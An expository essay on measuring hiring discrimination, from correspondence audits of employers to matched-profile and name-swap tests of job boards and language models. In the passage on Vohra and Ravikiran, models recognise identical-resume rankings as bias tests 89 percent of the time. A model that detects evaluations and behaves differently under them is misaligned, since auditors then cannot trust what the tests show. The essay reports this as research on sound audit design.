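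Unequal variance is plausible in studies of age discrimination because people's skills and careers diverge over time. Neumark, Burn and Button (2016), in *Experimental Age Discrimination Evidence and the Heckman Critique*, compared men aged 64 to 66 with men aged 29 to 31. In retail sales, 14.7 percent of the older men and 20.9 percent of the younger men got callbacks. Correcting for unequal variance reduced the estimated penalty from 4.4 percentage points to 0.5. For security jobs, the correction raised the penalty from 2.8 points to 5.8. But the skills on the retail resumes hardly affected callbacks, and the method uses only those effects to estimate the difference in variance. The corrected retail estimate has a standard error of 3.9 points, so it can't rule out a penalty as large as the original one.

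### Is a belief about variance discrimination?

Economists distinguish between taste discrimination, in which an employer dislikes a group, and statistical discrimination, in which an employer uses beliefs about a group to guess what an individual is like. A correspondence audit usually can't separate them, because an employer who avoids Black applicants out of hostility and one who assumes they are less reliable on average would produce the same gap in callbacks.

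This distinction may not matter for a legal claim, because US law prohibits both. Neumark and Rich cite a federal regulation that requires employers to consider people "on the basis of individual capacities" and not on characteristics generally attributed to their group. An employer who rejects a Black applicant because of a belief about Black workers' average reliability treats that applicant differently because of race. Using race to guess what a resume omits is therefore disparate treatment, which is the legal reply to the common criticism that employers in audits may only be guessing.

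It is less clear whether the reply also covers beliefs about variance. Neumark knew of no legal source that treats decisions based on such beliefs as discrimination, which is one reason he removes their effect. But the lack of a source doesn't establish that the practice is lawful. The regulation's wording seems broad enough to include variance, since a belief about how much a group's members differ is also a generalization about the group. And in the worked example, the applicant with the weak resume loses a callback because of a Black name, whichever belief the employer holds.

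Neumark's stronger reason is that researchers usually send resumes from a narrow range of quality, while employers receive a much wider one. Unequal variance hurts a group at one end of the wider range and helps it at the other, so a gap measured at one end is weak evidence of how employers treat applicants overall. A general penalty would apply across the whole range. This is a good argument for using the corrected figure to estimate how far employers undervalue Black workers in general, but the uncorrected gap is the right measure of whether employers treat a particular kind of application differently under another name.

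### What a name tells an employer

Names are imperfect signals of race. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis 2017) reports that only 18.9 percent of Black children born in New York State between 1994 and 2012 received a first name that Black mothers gave more often than white mothers did. Many of the others had names common in both groups, such as Anthony and Ashley. Researchers choose from the distinctive names, which may also signal social class. Gaddis cites Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt's finding from California birth records that more distinctively Black names are associated with less educated parents and poorer neighborhoods.

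Gaddis asked 7,881 Americans which race they associated with each of a set of names. Respondents identified as Black 92 percent of the names typically given by the least educated Black mothers, but only 60 percent of those typically given by the most educated. Across all the Black first names, respondents identified 83 percent as Black when the surname was typically Black and 67 percent when it was typically white.

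It is hard for researchers to choose names that signal race without also signaling family education. The names that signal race most clearly tend to be associated with less educated families, while names from more educated families often fail to signal race. When employers miss the signal, the audit understates the gap. If a quarter of employers don't recognize a name as Black and treat the applicant as white, a true gap of 4 points will show up as 3. Gaddis thinks differences in names may help explain why similar experiments disagree. Of three audits of for-profit college degrees carried out around the same time, the one that found no racial discrimination signaled race only through surnames.

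Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, directly tested whether names signal class in five surveys with 11,530 respondents. Respondents expected people with Black or Hispanic names to have less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with white names. In one survey, respondents knew what degree each person had, but still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with white names and the same degree. The difference was much smaller, though still present, when the degree came from an Ivy League university.

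An experiment has information equivalence when changing one attribute leaves people's beliefs about the others unchanged. These surveys suggest that audits using names often lack it. It is uncertain how much this matters for hiring. The surveys prompted people to think about class, which a recruiter skimming resumes may never do. Resumes also give direct evidence of education and work history, and Bertrand and Mullainathan found little sign that employers in their experiment inferred class from names. Crabtree and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in audits outside employment, where applicants usually reveal less about themselves.

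Researchers who want to separate race from class can test names in advance and choose Black and white names that people associate with the same class. They can also vary class independently, for example by randomly assigning an elite or an ordinary education to each name, and then check whether the racial gap changes. The second design shows how class affects racial discrimination without assuming that names carry no information about class. Crabtree and colleagues warn that trying to remove class may be a mistake. If employers see that an applicant is Black and therefore assume the applicant is poor, that assumption is part of how racial discrimination works, and an experiment that removes it will understate the discrimination.

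### Can an experiment vary race alone?

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu take this concern further. They argue that a racial category consists partly of the social positions and meanings that people attach to it. In their view, a researcher therefore cannot isolate race by removing these, or switch race while everything else stays the same.

If an application lists a degree from a historically Black university, many employers will assume that the applicant is Black, even if the researcher puts a typically white name at the top. Replacing the university with another one makes the names easier to swap, but the experiment will then miss any employer who looks down on degrees from historically Black universities. Random assignment doesn't settle which details count as race and which count as qualifications, so the researcher has to decide that before calling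 two applications "the same except for race".

Greiner and Rubin's answer is to treat the perceived trait as the cause. The callback gap then has a clear causal meaning, as the effect of using one set of names rather than another. But this leaves open which of the things an employer perceives along with race count as part of race. The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow compare race to a "bundle of sticks", some of which an experiment can vary separately. Crabtree and colleagues accept the comparison but doubt that researchers using names can always separate the parts.

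People who disagree about what race is can agree that changing the names caused the gap. They differ over how to describe cases in which the gap disappears once Black and white applicants seem to belong to the same class. If race is separable from class, the employers discriminated by class, and the researcher mistook this for racial discrimination. But if associations with class are part of what race is in that society, the employers discriminated by race in one of the usual ways. More data can show how much of the gap depends on perceived class, but not which description is right.

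### From the callback to the job offer

A callback is only an early step toward a job, and discrimination can continue after it. Lincoln Quillian, John Lee and Mariana Oliver found only 12 field experiments on race and ethnicity that followed applicants all the way to job offers, with more than 13,000 applications in total. *Evidence from Field Experiments in Hiring Shows Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination after the Callback* (2020) reports that majority applicants received 53 percent more callbacks than comparable minority applicants, and 145 percent more job offers. Majority applicants were therefore roughly 60 percent more likely to turn a callback into an offer (2.45 / 1.53 ≈ 1.6).

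The later stages are also harder to control, because someone has to attend the interview. Heckman and Siegelman pointed out that the organizers of one well-known set of in-person audits had told testers during training that discrimination was pervasive. Testers who expect discrimination may behave differently without meaning to. Such differences could account for some of the extra gap in offers, though they would have to be large to account for all of it.

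The callback gap is also a poor predictor of discrimination later in hiring. Quillian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between discrimination in callbacks and the additional discrimination between interview and offer. Equal callback rates in an audit therefore don't show that employers will treat the two groups equally at interview.

*When Correspondence Studies Fail to Detect Hiring Discrimination* (Cahuc, Carcillo and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which matched applications may have missed discrimination. In 2016, the researchers sent applications from fictitious 20-year-olds to French employers looking for receptionists, clerks and cleaners. Private employers called back applicants with North African names about half as often as those with French names, while public employers called back both groups equally. Yet when the researchers surveyed recruiters, they found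 about as much expressed prejudice against North Africans in the public sector as in the private sector. Earlier research had also found North Africans just as under-represented among new public employees as among new private ones.

The researchers explain this with a model in which interviews are costly and recruiters choose how many people to see. Public recruiters often have a budget for a particular post and lose it if the post stays empty, so filling the job is worth more to them. They invite more people, including minority applicants they are unlikely to choose, and discriminate in the final selection. When the researchers estimated the model with French labor data, discrimination after the interview was stronger in the public sector. They did not observe the final decisions, so this result depends on the model. But the model gives a plausible reason why recruiters might call back minority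 applicants at equal rates and still discriminate in hiring.

Callbacks may also be an imperfect measure of an employer's interest, because recruiting takes time and employers may pass over good applicants who seem unlikely to accept the job. Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019), in *Incentivized Resume Rating*, suggest this may be why several audits have found more callbacks for unemployed applicants than for employed ones.

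A callback can depend on both an employer's interest in a candidate and whether the employer expects the candidate to accept an offer. One study measured these separately by having companies that recruit at the University of Pennsylvania rate 40 resumes they knew were hypothetical. Employers gave one score for their interest in each candidate, assuming the candidate would accept, and another for the chance of acceptance. They had a reason to answer honestly because they would receive 10 resumes of real students chosen to match their ratings. On average, employers were as interested in women and minority candidates as in white men, although those hiring in science and engineering rated white women and minority men lower. Employers also thought white women were less likely than white men to accept an offer. In an ordinary audit, that belief could reduce callbacks for women even if employers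 valued them equally. Because it is still a belief about a group, the legal reply applies here too.

This method has its own weakness, because rating a hypothetical candidate commits the employer to nothing. Over 90 percent of these companies reported that they were trying to increase diversity, and they may have been more careful with the ratings than they are when deciding whom to interview.

### Jobs and applicants outside the experiment

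Correspondence audits can measure discrimination only in jobs that accept applications from strangers. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered newspaper advertisements. The companies that Kessler and colleagues studied mostly find graduates through relationships with universities and would probably have ignored an unsolicited resume. Employers also fill jobs through personal contacts and internal promotion. Discrimination in jobs filled in these ways could be more or less severe than in advertised ones.

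Real applicants also choose where to apply, while researchers choose for the fictitious ones. Black job seekers who learn which employers are hostile may avoid them. The average gap in an audit could then overstate how many callbacks they lose, and it would not measure the harm of having fewer places to apply. In a 2010 draft of his paper, Neumark sets aside the question of what audits reveal about the labor market as a whole, which Heckman and Siegelman had also raised.

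The invented applicants also don't represent real job seekers. They are given equivalent schooling and experience, which may differ between real Black and white applicants, and most Black Americans don't have the kind of name these experiments use. An employer may not learn that an applicant named Anthony is Black until the interview, a stage that correspondence audits don't cover.

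## When can matched inputs be sent to a hiring algorithm?

Researchers can run a matched test on software as well as on employers if they can supply its inputs and see its output. Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, created pairs of fictitious job seekers on China's four largest job boards and recorded which vacancies each board recommended to them. These boards' software ranks jobs for a candidate, whereas LinkedIn's recruiter search ranks candidates for an employer. Outsiders can test job recommenders much more easily because the results appear in the job seeker's own account.

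### Matched profiles on Chinese job boards

The researchers registered 2,240 profiles. The man and the woman in each pair had the same education, experience, current job and city, and wanted the same kind of work. Only the declared gender and the name differed. On each board, the pairs covered 35 types of job, four cities and two ages.

Between July 2020 and April 2021, the profiles received 177,320 recommendations. Of the ads that a profile received, 87.6% also went to the other member of the pair. The table shows how the women's ads differed from the men's, first among the ads that only one member saw and then across all ads.

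| | Ads shown to only one of the pair | All recommended ads |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised pay | 1.5% lower | 0.2% lower |
| Experience requested | 7.2% less | 0.9% less |
| Chance that the firm has at least 1,000 employees | 2.7 points lower | 0.3 points lower |
| Stereotypically female wording | 0.58 standard deviations more | 0.07 standard deviations more |
| Stereotypically male wording | 0.13 standard deviations less | 0.02 standard deviations less |

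The second column is 12.4 percent of the first, because ads that both members saw add nothing to the gap. To measure wording, the researchers scored the 172 most common words and phrases in the ads using published word lists, surveys in two countries and ChatGPT. Women saw more ads that mentioned patience, carefulness or facial features, while men saw more that mentioned leadership or night work.

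### How the researchers traced the cause

A job board's software could produce these gaps by matching the content of a profile to the content of job ads, by responding to recruiters who have looked at the profile, or by learning from the jobs the person has already applied for. Zhang and Kuhn separated these three causes by controlling when each kind of information became available.

1. They published both profiles in a pair at the same time and immediately recorded the recommended ads. Nobody had clicked on anything yet, so the software knew nothing about these people except what was in their profiles.
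2. Two weeks later, they recorded the top ten ads again. Recruiters had now had time to find the profiles, but the profiles had not applied for any jobs.
3. Each profile then applied for its top ten jobs, and the researchers refreshed the page and recorded the new list. They repeated this twice, at two-week intervals.

Among ads that only one member of a pair saw, most of the gaps were about as large at the first step as over the whole experiment, but the initial pay gap was somewhat smaller and not statistically significant. Since the profiles differed only in gender and name, the software must have used at least one of them. Zhang and Kuhn conclude that it used the gender field, which every user had to fill in and which the boards can legally use in China. They are very likely right, but the experiment can't prove it because the name and the field always changed together.

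Different lists alone would not have shown that gender mattered. Two identical profiles may get different ads because the software handles them one after the other, or because it is designed to spread good matches among its users. But chance differences of this kind would not consistently send men to larger firms.

As the experiment went on, the share of ads that only one member of a pair saw rose from 9.7 to 17.6 percent. Most of the gaps in job characteristics didn't grow significantly, and Zhang and Kuhn conclude that recruiters' reactions and past applications contributed relatively little. But the gap in stereotypically female wording across all ads more than doubled, from about 0.04 to 0.10 standard deviations, so what happened after the profiles went live mattered quite a lot for that measure.

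The later gaps also have a different meaning from the first ones, because by then recruiters had viewed some profiles more than others and the man and woman in a pair had applied for partly different jobs, so their records no longer matched. The gaps are still effects of the declared gender, since the pairs started out otherwise identical. But they include recruiters' reactions, so they are not direct effects of gender on the software's latest recommendations. They also depend on the fictitious workers always applying for the jobs at the top of the list. A real woman who ignored stereotyped suggestions might have received different ones later.

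The boards were unusually easy to test. Registration was free, and the boards generated resumes from a form, so the researchers did not have to invent elaborate life stories. Some boards blocked suspicious accounts, but the researchers still collected about 99 percent of the recommendations they had planned, and the missing share did not depend on gender. Serious interference was also unlikely. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and Kuhn (2024) argue that 2,240 profiles are too few to disturb markets with millions of postings.

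### Swapping names in language models

When researchers can run the software themselves, they can submit the same resume under two names and see both potential outcomes, which is impossible with an employer. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, they can observe the direct effect of the name for each resume.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used this approach on embedding models in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. These models turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar the texts are. Wilson and Caliskan simulated a search in which the models matched resumes to jobs. According to a summary by Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, the models reproduced many of the race and gender disparities found in older hiring software.

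Later results are less uniform. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models, each on 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles modeled on the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters. The models answered "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered "yes" for white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. Every later model tested either showed no significant gap or favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while most of the later models favored women.

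Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods caused the reversal. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and the "before" side of the comparison is only one model.

In their data, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 3.01-point gap, gave different answers to the two members of 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent of the total. It favored the Black name in roughly 2,180 of these pairs and the white name in roughly 1,460. Differences in opposite directions cancel out in the average, so the name affected far more applications than the gap suggests. Not all of the differing answers are due to race, since a model may also respond differently to two names of the same race.

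Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less sign of a consistent preference. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model rated candidates one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white names and other groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the gap in yes-or-no decisions between Black and white names was 0.2 points, well within chance error. Ratings favored Black names by 0.05 on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after correction either.

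The study also found a problem with the usual test, in which the models rank four copies of one resume under different names. The models declared a tie every time, but they also did so when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties don't show anything specific to race. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on disguised groups, in which the candidates differed in quality and each race appeared equally often at every quality level. The models volunteered that explanation for only 2 percent of these groups.

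### From a model to a product

A name swap of this kind measures how a model responds to a particular prompt, but an employer buys a product that may combine the same model with other instructions, filters and data. Gao and colleagues gave every model one fixed prompt, which listed the firm, job title, location and posting date but not the job description. A commercial screening tool would normally have the description, and perhaps the employer's own questions and records of past hires. It might also remove applicants' names, or reject people without a required license before their applications reach the model.

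Even small features of the setup can affect the results. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first moved a candidate up by 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable to that of any demographic group. They conclude that an audit certifies only the interface and wording it tests, and that their own results certify no deployed system.

A product may also use several models in sequence. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly one million summaries of resumes under different names. The facts in the summaries hardly changed with the name, but the evaluative language did, mostly in the most extreme summaries and especially with open-source models. When another model made simulated hiring decisions from these summaries, the decisions were unstable in both directions and did not consistently penalize one group. An audit that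 measures only the average gap might miss this instability, and testing the second model on the original resumes would not reveal it.

The effect of a small change in score also depends on the competition. Suppose a woman's name lowers a candidate's score by one point, and the recruiter sees the top 25. The name can change who appears on the page if the 25th and 26th candidates are half a point apart, but not if they are five points apart. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, found a similar pattern when they ranked synthetic resumes with a model meant to represent the core of modern matching systems. Changes in score were within their tolerance for every group signal, but a measure of how far candidates moved in the ranking was borderline. They used only 100 base candidates and five jobs, and did not test a live product.

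These tests are still useful, since a developer who finds a large gap in a component has good reason to look for it in the product. But an outsider cannot infer the product's gap from the component's, because the rest of the system may remove a bias or add one.

### What blocks the method on live systems

To test the product itself, an auditor has to get matched candidates into it. The most obvious obstacles are the spam detection and identity checks that Behzad and colleagues encountered on LinkedIn. A professional network has more reason than a simple job board to verify that its members are real, and more information to do it with.

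Some inputs are also very hard to invent. LinkedIn's ranking depends partly on how likely a candidate is to reply to a recruiter, which may depend on how that person has used the site. A fictitious candidate's contacts would also have to be fictitious or agree to take part. The vendor pymetrics assesses applicants by how they play computer games. To match two applicants, an auditor would have to reproduce the same choices and reaction times under two names, much like the old problem of training two actors to behave identically in an interview.

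An auditor can avoid the problem by testing new profiles with no history, as Zhang and Kuhn did in their first step. This isolates the effect of the profile's content very well, but it measures only how the system treats newcomers, who are a minority of the people in a recruiter's search results.

Getting access to the output can be just as difficult. To use LinkedIn's full recruiter product, Behzad and colleagues would have needed an established company, a meeting with a sales representative and many thousands of dollars a year. The cheaper version is limited to 1,000 results per search and 2,000 candidates a day, and it shows only people within three connections of the account holder. A fictitious candidate would therefore need a link to the auditor's network to appear. The auditor must also avoid opening profiles, because LinkedIn uses a searcher's behavior to adjust later rankings.

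Terms of service add a legal risk because they commonly forbid fake accounts and automated data collection. *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) was brought by researchers who planned to test hiring sites for discrimination with fake accounts. A US federal court concluded that breaking a site's terms is not in itself a crime under the main federal computer-misuse law. A company can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract.

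Kessler and colleagues also point out that fake resumes waste employers' time and can hurt real job seekers whose resumes resemble them. An employer who gets no answer from several invented applicants may stop contacting people like them. Zhang and Kuhn sent about 67,000 applications from fake profiles to real employers, although recruiters seldom contacted the fake applicants. The first step of their study required no applications, so a study that stopped there would have taken almost none of recruiters' time.

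A test of candidate search can't avoid the harm so easily. If two fictitious candidates appear among the first 25 results, they push two real ones onto the second page, where fewer recruiters will see them. A few such searches would be enough to detect large differences between groups, but detecting small ones would take thousands. Test accounts that real recruiters never see would avoid displacing real candidates, and Behzad and colleagues have asked LinkedIn to allow them.

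### Software that never reads the name

Even with full access, a name swap can miss an important kind of disparity. If a vendor deletes names before its software scores resumes, the audit will find a direct effect of exactly zero, no matter how much the software disadvantages women in other ways.

A well-known example is an internal recruiting tool at Amazon that learned to penalize resumes containing the word "women's", according to a 2018 news report that Yashwant and colleagues cite. In practice, this penalty would fall almost entirely on women, but if the tool ignored first names, an audit that changed only the name would miss it. If the auditor sent a resume listing a women's chess club once as John and once as Joan, the tool would mark down both versions equally and the gap between them would be zero. The gap would also be zero if the resume didn't mention the club, because neither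 version would be marked down. The auditor would discover the penalty only by changing the word itself.

Deleting names doesn't reliably hide a person's group from a language model. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. It also cites a study in which nine open-weight models could infer demographic identity from the prose of resumes with the identifying details removed.

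Auditors can vary more than the name, as Yashwant and colleagues do with signals of age, disability, language and place of residence. But each added signal makes it harder to claim that the two candidates are equally qualified. For example, an employer may have a legitimate interest in which languages someone speaks. This approach also covers only the proxies the auditor has thought of, and software can learn from many other small differences between real men and women.

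Zhang and Kuhn suggest that job boards stop using gender as an input. If the boards also stopped using names, this would eliminate any systematic gap between the study's newly published male and female profiles, because nothing else distinguished them. It might do much less for real men and women, whose education and work histories differ. Only data on real users can show how large the remaining gap would be.

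### What employer audits reveal about the software behind them

A correspondence audit of employers may already be testing software without the researchers knowing. If a program screens applications before a recruiter reads them, the callback gap combines the effects of both. Suppose the program passes 50 percent of applications with white names and 40 percent of those with Black names, and recruiters call half of the applicants who pass. The callback rates are 25 and 20 percent. They would be the same if the program passed half of each group and recruiters then called, of those who passed, 50 percent of the white-named applicants and 40 percent of the Black-named ones. The audit measures the name's total effect on callbacks, but researchers can't tell from it how much comes from the program and how much from the recruiters.

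Kline and colleagues looked for the influence of software by comparing the outside providers that hosted hiring websites for 83 of their 108 companies. If some providers' screening programs discriminated and others didn't, racial gaps should have varied a lot between providers. But the standard deviation was only 0.6 percentage points across providers, compared with 1.9 across companies. The paper states that providers explain 0.1 percent of the variation between companies, but this appears to be a misplaced decimal point, since the reported standard deviations give (0.6 / 1.9)², or about 10 percent.

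Ten percent is still small compared with the 58 percent that industry explains. The researchers also found that gaps did not differ significantly between companies that required cognitive and personality tests and those that did not. These results are fairly good evidence that the choice of provider was not the main reason some companies discriminated more than others.

A lack of variation between providers is weak evidence that screening software was fair, because every provider's software could have the same bias. Companies can also use a provider's website without its screening tools, or set up the same tools differently. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of pymetrics' recommendations at 156 employers, found adverse impact against Black applicants in about 11 percent of positions, so a single vendor's results can vary greatly from one job to another. Because Kline and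 colleagues changed names, their experiment could not detect software that ignores names but disadvantages Black applicants through proxies.

A field experiment designed at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School would separate the effects of software from those of recruiters more directly. The Mack Institute's *The Prevalence and Consequences of Algorithms in Hiring* describes a plan to apply for thousands of jobs and hide the text of the job posting in half of the resumes, where software can read it but a person can't. If the hidden text raises the callback rate, software must be involved in the decision. The researchers also plan to vary race and gender to see whether the software affects some groups differently. The institute still listed the project as a funded proposal in July 2026, and no results appear to have been published.

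A smaller increase in callbacks for Black-named applicants would not necessarily mean that the software is biased. Suppose the hidden text raises the program's pass rate from 50 to 60 percent for everyone, and recruiters then call 50 percent of the white-named applicants who pass and 40 percent of the Black-named ones. Callbacks rise by 5 points for white names, from 25 to 30 percent, but by only 4 points for Black names, from 20 to 24 percent, although only the recruiters discriminate. Both rates rise by a fifth, so comparing proportional increases would correctly show no bias in the software. This comparison would be reliable in general only if recruiters treat the extra applicants who pass because of the hidden text like those who would have passed anyway. The results would be even harder to interpret if an employer's software detects hidden text and rejects the resume.

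## What is lost when inputs cannot be matched?

An auditor who cannot enter matched profiles into a ranking system has to compare real people, who may differ in ways the auditor can't see. In the earlier search pool, one such difference made software that never used gender look biased. Hidden differences can also make a system that discriminates look fair.

### Three systems that judge the same people

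Suppose three systems each evaluate the same 100 men and 100 women, who all have the same visible skills. Each system evaluates every person independently of the others. The auditor doesn't know that 30 of the men and 20 of the women have a high reply rate, meaning they have usually answered recruiters' messages, or that 10 of the men and 50 of the women have marked themselves as open to work.

- System A ignores gender and shortlists everyone with a high reply rate.
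- System B ignores reply rates and shortlists 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women.
- System C favors people who are open to work but penalizes women. Among people who are open to work, it shortlists 70 percent of men and 50 percent of women. Among everyone else, it shortlists 20 percent of men and no women.

When B or C takes only some of a group, it chooses by account number, which is unrelated to gender or the hidden features.

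An observational auditor counts the men and women on each shortlist. An auditor who can match inputs submits all 200 profiles twice, once as men and once as women, keeping everything else the same, including the hidden features.

| | Real men shortlisted | Real women shortlisted | All 200 profiles submitted as men | All 200 profiles submitted as women | Direct effect of a woman's profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
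| System A | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 50 shortlisted | 50 shortlisted | 0 |
| System B | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60 shortlisted | 40 shortlisted | −10 points |
| System C | 25 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 70 shortlisted | 30 shortlisted | −20 points |

The figures for System C come from 60 profiles that are open to work and 140 that are not. When the profiles are submitted as men, it shortlists 42 of the 60 and 28 of the 140. When they are submitted as women, it shortlists 30 of the 60 and none of the 140.

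The observational auditor sees identical results from A and B, although only B discriminates directly. The same auditor would clear C, which discriminates more than B. Adjusting for skills would not help, because everyone has the same skills. The matched test gives a different result for each system.

### Why knowing more about outcomes may not help

Even knowing which candidates later did well in the job may not let the auditor separate A from B. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) proves this with two scores that predict an outcome such as whether someone will repay a loan. One score adds the person's group to another feature, such as financial activity, and the other uses only the person's wealth. The numbers are chosen so that group, score and repayment are related in exactly the same way in both cases, which means no test based on those three things can show which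 score uses the group.

Access to the features also doesn't help much by itself, because one score could use a person's wealth while the other uses two inputs that add up to it. An auditor would still need to know, or assume, what causes what. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) makes the same point about a decision that gender may affect directly or only through a person's choice of department. Both explanations can fit the same data, but people may judge one fair and the other unfair.

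### The omitted-feature formula

A short formula gives the size of the auditor's error. Suppose that, among people with the same visible features, the chance of making the shortlist is a baseline α, plus τ if the person is a woman, plus γ if the person has some hidden feature. Here τ is the direct effect, and γ is the weight the system gives to the hidden feature. Let h_w and h_m be the shares of women and men who have the hidden feature.

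1. The shortlisting rate for women is α + τ + γ × h_w.
2. The shortlisting rate for men is α + γ × h_m.
3. Subtracting the men's rate from the women's leaves τ + γ × (h_w − h_m).

In words:

**Adjusted gap = direct effect + (weight on the hidden feature × difference in that feature between groups at equal observed features)**

The formula reproduces the results for all three systems.

| | Hidden feature | Direct effect | Weight | Women's share minus men's share | Adjusted gap |
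|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | High reply rate | 0 | 100 points | −0.10 | −10 points |
| System B | High reply rate | −10 points | 0 | −0.10 | −10 points |
| System C | Open to work | −20 points | 50 points | +0.40 | 0 |

Statisticians call the added term omitted-variable bias. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, summarize it as the hidden feature's "impact times its imbalance", so the bias is zero if either part is zero. Women also have lower reply rates in System B, but this causes no bias because B gives reply rates no weight. The bias in System A would disappear if men and women replied equally often.

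In a correspondence audit, random assignment makes the imbalance zero on average, so the added term is zero on average too.

If a system uses several hidden features, each one adds its own term. The simple formula is no longer exact if the weight differs between men and women, or if features matter only in combination. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) derives a more general version that also covers complicated models, in which the bias is the product of a factor that researchers can estimate from the data and one that they can't. The first factor is smaller when the visible features explain more of the outcome, but larger when they closely predict a person's group. Recording more about each candidate can therefore leave more room for bias if the added details mostly reveal gender rather than explain the ranking.

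Hidden features are probably common. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, call omitted-variable bias "the rule rather than the exception". They argue that it is too expensive to measure everything relevant to a decision, and that most of what is left out is probably at least weakly related to race or gender. One example of a hidden feature is LinkedIn's prediction of who will reply to a recruiter, which outsiders can't see.

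### Why the direction of the bias is unknown

If a system rewards a feature that women have less often, the adjusted gap will overstate direct discrimination against them. If women have the feature more often, the gap will understate the discrimination or hide it. Both conclusions reverse if the system penalizes the feature.

Researchers often reason informally about these two directions. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (Strezhnev, 2026) describes this as trying to "sign the bias". It works only if researchers know something about both directions from outside the data. An auditor can reasonably guess that a recruiting tool ranks people higher if they answer messages. It is harder to guess whether women answer more often than men with the same skills. They might answer less because the jobs they hear about suit them less well, or more because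 they receive fewer messages. For some features, it is unclear even whether the system ranks candidates higher or lower for having them. Ten years with the same employer could raise a candidate's ranking as a sign of reliability, or lower it as a sign that the candidate won't move.

When several features are hidden, knowing which way each one shifts the measured gap may not be enough. If one makes the gap look worse for women and another makes it look better, the auditor also needs to know which effect is larger.

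Gaebler and colleagues simulated a case in which the bias hides discrimination. In the simulation, prosecutors decide whom to charge using a suspect's race, criminal history and arrest report. They charge more often when the report describes a drug deal, and arrested Black suspects are less likely to have such a report. An analyst who never sees the reports therefore underestimates the discrimination against Black suspects. This happened in all 25 versions of the simulation, but only because the researchers had chosen that pattern of reports. If Black suspects had been more likely to have such a report, the analyst would have overestimated the discrimination.

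### Why a larger sample does not help

An audit's estimate can be wrong because of sampling error or bias. Sampling error arises because chance affects which people or searches are in the audit, and it shrinks as the audit grows. Bias is the error that would remain however large the audit became. A confidence interval normally accounts only for sampling error.

The table below treats the candidates as a sample from many similar searches and assumes that Systems A and C keep producing the same shortlisting rates.

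| | System A | System C |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gap | −10 points | 0 |
| 95 percent interval, 100 men and 100 women | −21.9 to 1.9 | −12.0 to 12.0 |
| 95 percent interval, 10,000 men and 10,000 women | −11.2 to −8.8 | −1.2 to 1.2 |
| True direct effect | 0 | −20 points |

With 100 people in each group, the interval for System A includes the true direct effect only because it is so wide. The larger audit's interval excludes the true effect, yet that audit would look much more convincing. For System C, both intervals exclude the true effect, and the larger audit would be stronger evidence for the wrong conclusion.

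The simulated prosecutor gives the same result. Each simulated dataset covered 100,000 people, about a quarter of whom were arrested. When the analysis included the arrest reports, 94 to 96 percent of the 95 percent intervals contained the true effect, as they should. Without the reports, only 1 to 30 percent did. Applying the formula to the published settings gives a bias of only about 2 percentage points, when the true effect was between 20 and 40. But with so much data, the intervals were even narrower than this bias, so most of them missed the true effect.

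Cinelli and Hazlett therefore describe robustness to hidden features as "impervious to sample size considerations". An auditor of System A would learn nothing about the direct effect from another 10,000 candidates, but could learn a lot from the reply rates of the original 200. Among people with the same reply rate, System A treats men and women identically and System B does not.

Bias can also come from who is in the sample. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with official records from 2021. The larger survey, with a median sample of 25,000, overstated the share of vaccinated adults by an average of 37 percentage points. The smaller one, with a median sample of 2,700 but a more careful design, was off by 14 points. The errors came from the choice of respondents, not an omitted feature, but a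 hiring audit can fail in the same way if its searches are unlike the ones recruiters run.

### What else the auditor can no longer control

With matched inputs, an auditor can choose which kinds of candidates to compare. To test whether a system treats women with long welding careers fairly, the auditor can write 500 profiles of such women and 500 matching profiles of men. An observational auditor can compare only the candidates already in the pool. If a search for senior welders returns 200 men and three women, the auditor will learn very little about how the system treats women in that trade. More searches may find a few more women, but they might work in different places or have different specialties.

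The observational auditor also can't be sure that the system used the information on the screen. It may have scored an older copy of a profile, or read a person's gender from a data field when the auditor had to guess it from a first name. Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021), in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, note that outside auditors almost never have all the features an algorithm used. Even a platform's own staff often can't reconstruct them later, because the company may not keep the data for privacy reasons. If they could, there might still be too many features to find men and women who match on all of them. An auditor who submits the inputs at least knows what they were, though the system may add other information.

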